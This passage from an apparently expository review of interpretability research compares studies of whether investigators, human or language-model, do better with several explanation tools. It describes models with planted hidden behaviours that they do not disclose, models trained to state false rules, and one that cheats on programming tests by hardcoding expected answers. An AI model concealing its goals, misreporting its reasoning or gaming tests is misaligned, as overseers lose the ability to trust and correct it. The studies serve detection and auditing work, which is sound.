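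In the hail model, a measure of radar reflectivity between 3 and 5 kilometres up had a median rank of first, but some methods ranked it among the least important features. An average rank would have put it somewhere in the middle, giving a forecaster no reason to look into it. The regression had learned the opposite of the measure's real relationship with hail and was using it to offset other features correlated with it. The model needed the measure while those features were present, but once the researchers had reduced the whole set of features, a model without it did almost as well.

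## Tests of whether combined methods help an investigator

The most direct test of whether several methods are better than one is to give them to an investigator with a task and count the successes. In most studies, the investigator either predicts what a model will do on new inputs or looks for a fault or habit that the researchers planted so that they could check the answer. A good test of combining methods compares investigators given several methods with investigators given each method alone. Two older studies did this with human subjects. The newer and larger studies use language models as investigators and have mostly added one tool at a time.

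### People who saw several explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME and three other methods, expecting the four to be complementary. The other three were Anchor, which finds a short rule that nearly guarantees the prediction; a decision-boundary method, which shows a few edits that would flip it; and a prototype method, which shows a known case that the model treats as similar. The subjects were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They saw either one kind of explanation or all four, for a network that classified film reviews or one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

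Each student predicted the network's outputs without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In some tests the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the outputs for new cases. In others they saw a case with its prediction and had to say what the network would do with an edited version. The researchers included equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, so knowing the true answer was no help. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

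| Explanations | Income data | Film reviews | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The table divides the same answers once by data set and once by task. On the income data, LIME alone raised accuracy by 11.25 points (p = 0.014), and the combination raised it by 0.33 points (p = 0.952).

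The estimated improvement was smaller with all four methods than with LIME alone, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that adding the other three did any harm. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and from −10 to +11 for all four methods. The gap between the two estimates is 11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14 if their errors are independent. LIME's improvement could also be due to chance. The table contains 20 comparisons, and if explanations had no effect, we would expect about one of them to reach p < 0.05. Two did, the LIME result and the prototype method's result on edited cases.

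The combination did better when students could look at the explanations while answering, as they could with edited cases. With new cases they had to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, and some complained that this was difficult. Four explanations for each example make 64 things to remember, which would explain the pattern, though the difference between +7.4 and −2.1 could also be due to chance.

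Students rated the combination second only to LIME on both datasets, giving it 5.10 on the income data and 4.47 on film reviews, on a scale from 1 to 7. But Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. On film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People's ratings of a set of explanations are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations improve their predictions.

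In one case, students needed to know which words were necessary for a network's verdict, but none of four explanation methods showed them. The network gave a positive verdict on a review that called a film bittersweet and "rich with human events". It gave a negative verdict on an edited version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor had identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive verdict, which doesn't show what happens without the word. LIME gave tiny weights to all five words it listed, including the three that changed. The decision-boundary method showed a different edit that flipped the verdict, and the prototype method showed a similar review without marking any words as important. After seeing explanations, the students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

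In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result with planted faults. They trained an image classifier to make 12 specific mistakes. For example, a small smiley sticker made it label any picture a bullfrog, and a fork in a photograph made it label the photograph a cicada. They then used nine tools to generate or select pictures that pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer, hoping the pictures would resemble whatever triggered the mistake. A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each fault, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

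The group with all nine tools did best on average, but not by a statistically significant margin. No single tool brought people to 50% correct, where guessing would give 12.5%. Some tools worked on one fault and failed on another for no obvious reason, so an investigator who can't predict which tool will work has good reason to try several. No tool worked well on faults triggered by the style of a whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and combining tools can't help where all of them fail.

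The quiz also favoured combining tools. One recognisable picture among many is enough to pick the right option from a list of eight, and the useless pictures may not point to any option. Someone searching for an unknown fault has no list and would have to follow up each false lead. The nine tools also did not provide nine independent sources of evidence, since three were variants of one technique.

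All nine tools produce pictures of possible triggers, whereas attribution methods can only mark parts of an image the investigator already has. Casper and colleagues separately tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and LRP, on images that contained the planted stickers. Most struggled to locate the sticker better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers up parts of the image and records the change in output, consistently did better.

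### One extra tool for an automated investigator

Human subjects are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. It examined 56 versions of another model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes. The versions don't disclose the behaviour when asked. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, each condition had 896 runs.

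With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the three best tools, it succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Each of these tools had a helper model write many varied prompts, then returned all the responses to the investigator. When the investigator had to write the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, about the same as with chat alone. The improvement therefore came from the helper's work.

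Five tools used the model's internals. Two of them steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. The others were sparse autoencoders, a logit lens (which converts intermediate activations into the words they would predict) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model under examination:

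- In the group of models that was easiest to audit, the five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- In another group they made almost no difference.
- In the remaining two groups, average success was 3.5 and 3.8 points lower with an internal tool than without one.

The average effect across all four groups was close to zero. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little for any group, and steering the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3%.

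An investigator that can ask a model unlimited questions may find the answer without looking inside it, in which case a tool for examining the model's internals adds little. Zhong and colleagues, whose inequality limits how much a further method can help to the new information it provides, designed their experiment around this problem. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models could also state their rule truthfully, some stated a false rule based on different facts, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves.

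The investigator saw only ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one method. One language model used this material to propose a rule, and another applied the rule to 90 further cases. These are the percentages of answers it predicted correctly:

| Added to the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
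| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a gradient method that borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. When models gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. When a model's explanation was true, relying on it worked better than any internal method. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, but comparisons between methods should be more precise because every method was tested on the same models and cases.

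Gradients were most valuable when the investigator had little other evidence. With three cases instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when models gave no explanation or a false one. Plain gradients did no better than a simple program that never looked inside the model. The program sampled 200,000 possible rules, kept those that fitted the ten cases and combined their votes. It scored 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for those with false ones. However, it was given the kind of rule to look for, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

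### Evidence that investigators did not use

Before running their experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools with a quicker test, in which a language model that had been told the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output was evidence for it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the investigator, which hadn't been told the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

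**The investigator used its tools too rarely or badly.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools, the investigator never used it. Another tool let the investigator write the opening words of the model's reply, but it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The versions with a helper model avoided this problem because they did the work automatically.

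**Noisy output drew the investigator away from better ideas.** One extra tool supplied 50 summaries of a second automated auditor's earlier conversations with the model. These lowered overall success from 35.5% to 30.9%. Investigators that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that investigators with chat alone almost never raised. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

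**The investigator had useful evidence but missed what it showed.** One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. It also misinterpreted evidence in ordinary text. When summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the investigator took this for flattery.

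A tool can also supply only part of what its user needs. In the experiment with hidden rules, Zhong and colleagues scored how well the investigator identified the facts that mattered. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. An investigator who knows that a model uses price and horsepower still has to find the cut-offs. A rule that uses three facts contains seven splits, and ten cases are rarely enough to locate them all.

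The sparse autoencoder, by contrast, showed which facts were in the description but not which of them the decision depended on. For a model that said yes to a car only if it was second-hand, the latents included one for the condition of goods and another for the BMW brand, because the description mentioned both. Zhong and colleagues measured how well each method's scores separated models that used a given fact from models that ignored it. Relevance patching scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Sparse autoencoders scored about 0.5, so an investigator could not have used their scores to tell the two kinds of model apart.

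A disappointing result can come from either the investigator or the tool. The clue was there in the case of the cheating programmer, and a better investigator might have followed it up. In the used car case, the tool had left out the fact that the investigator needed. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one may narrow the gap in cases like the programmer's.

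### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces inside it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour that had arisen on its own, mostly in answers to real users' messages. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code takes two numbers called "max" and "min" and returns a random number, but "max" isn't really the maximum. When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

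The researchers automated this kind of experiment and turned the results into 1,294 claims about Gemma, half of them true. Each claim was that a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong language model, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It used either the conversation alone or one of three tools for examining Gemma's internals as well: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

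None of the tools helped. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried for Gemma. A second target model and two other investigators, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same result. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the instructions for each tool, without success. A weak investigator is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

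Claude Opus 4.8 did use the tools' output, and its answers changed as a result. The changes were sometimes improvements, but cases in which the output was misleading or lacked the relevant fact cancelled the gains. The output almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but left out the link between them. Among the claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6%. Similarly, in the used-car example, the latents described what was in the input but did not show what the decision depended on.

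Internal tools had done better in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator only has to notice that concept. A natural cause, such as a misleading name, is harder to pick out because it is already in the prompt, among hundreds of other details that had no effect.

Their test has limits too. The investigator could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This excluded activation patching and steering, which provide better evidence of causes. Nobody knows how high a perfect investigator would have scored. Anyone who can edit the prompt could also try the edit and see what happens. Internal tools are most needed where no such check exists, for instance to find out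 whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles bring no clear gains to automated investigators, but they cite work by Karvonen's group for this, so it is not separate evidence.

### Testing the combination itself

| Study | Investigator | Several methods together? |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Students | Yes, four that answer different questions |
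| Casper and colleagues | Members of the public | Yes, nine that answer the same question |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Language model | One tool added to chat |
| Zhong and colleagues | Language models | One method at a time, except in a separate search |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Language models | One tool added to the conversation |

Only the experiment with students directly tests whether methods complement one another, and it was too small to establish much. The picture quiz applied nine tools to the same question. It tests whether pooling them makes a person less likely to miss the answer, which is closer to corroboration.

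Where sparse autoencoders did poorly in the main comparisons of 2026, they added little to chat, to ten known cases or to a conversation. Those results don't show how much sparse autoencoders and gradients would add to each other. The comparisons are still relevant to whether methods complement each other, because an investigator that can question a model and also read its activations has two very different kinds of evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that reading activations sometimes helped. In one group of models, an investigator with only chat detected a bias against regulating AI in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, though activation oracles reached 14 and two of the prompting tools reached 15.

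The conversation summaries show how an average can hide complementing. They lowered success overall, but for the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes they raised it from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. For a strong concern with animal welfare, success fell from 60 runs to 37. Suppose an auditor can afford two separate investigations and pools their guesses. If the chances are the same in every run, the rates work out as follows:

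| Two investigations | Agreeing with mistakes | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both with chat alone | 46% | 99.6% |
| One with chat alone, one with summaries | 74% | 97% |

For these two behaviours, a pair of investigators does better with a tool that makes a single investigator worse on average. Because the two investigate separately, the summaries can distract only one of them. The calculation is rough, because some versions of the model were harder to audit than others and the researchers chose to report these two behaviours as striking examples. It also allows each pair 20 guesses. But it suggests that how an auditor combines two tools can matter as much as which tools they are.

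Sheshadri and colleagues never gave the investigator two internal tools at once. An automated search by Zhong and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They had a coding agent, Claude Code, improve an investigator that started with both gradients and the model's own explanation. The agent tried 78 versions in about 25 hours. The best one predicted 82.7% of answers on the car-buying task used in the search, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. In the other scenarios, the figures were 80.6% and 79.2%. Most of these gains are within the margin of error, and they can't all be attributed to the combination, because the best version also had clearer instructions and a program that proposed simple rules.

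When models gave false explanations, the explanation alone lowered the investigator's accuracy to 73.1%, from 75.0% with no help. With both the explanation and the gradients, accuracy was 79.5%, slightly higher than with relevance patching alone. The gradients apparently kept the investigator from accepting the false rule.

Claude Code also tried adding sparse autoencoder latents, attention weights, hidden activations and probes to the gradients, and discarded them all because they didn't help. This is only weak evidence against combining many internal tools, because Claude Code tested each addition on an investigator already tuned to work with gradients, and early in the search the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next.

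A cleaner experiment would divide investigators into four groups, giving them neither of two tools, only the first, only the second, or both, and would allow everyone the same time and number of guesses. It would also need to be large. If investigators with the better tool succeed half the time and adding the other tool raises that by 5 percentage points, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 1,570 independent trials in each group. A 10-point difference takes about 390. Hase and Bansal had 254 answers from the students who saw all four explanations of the income data, and each student gave several of those answers.
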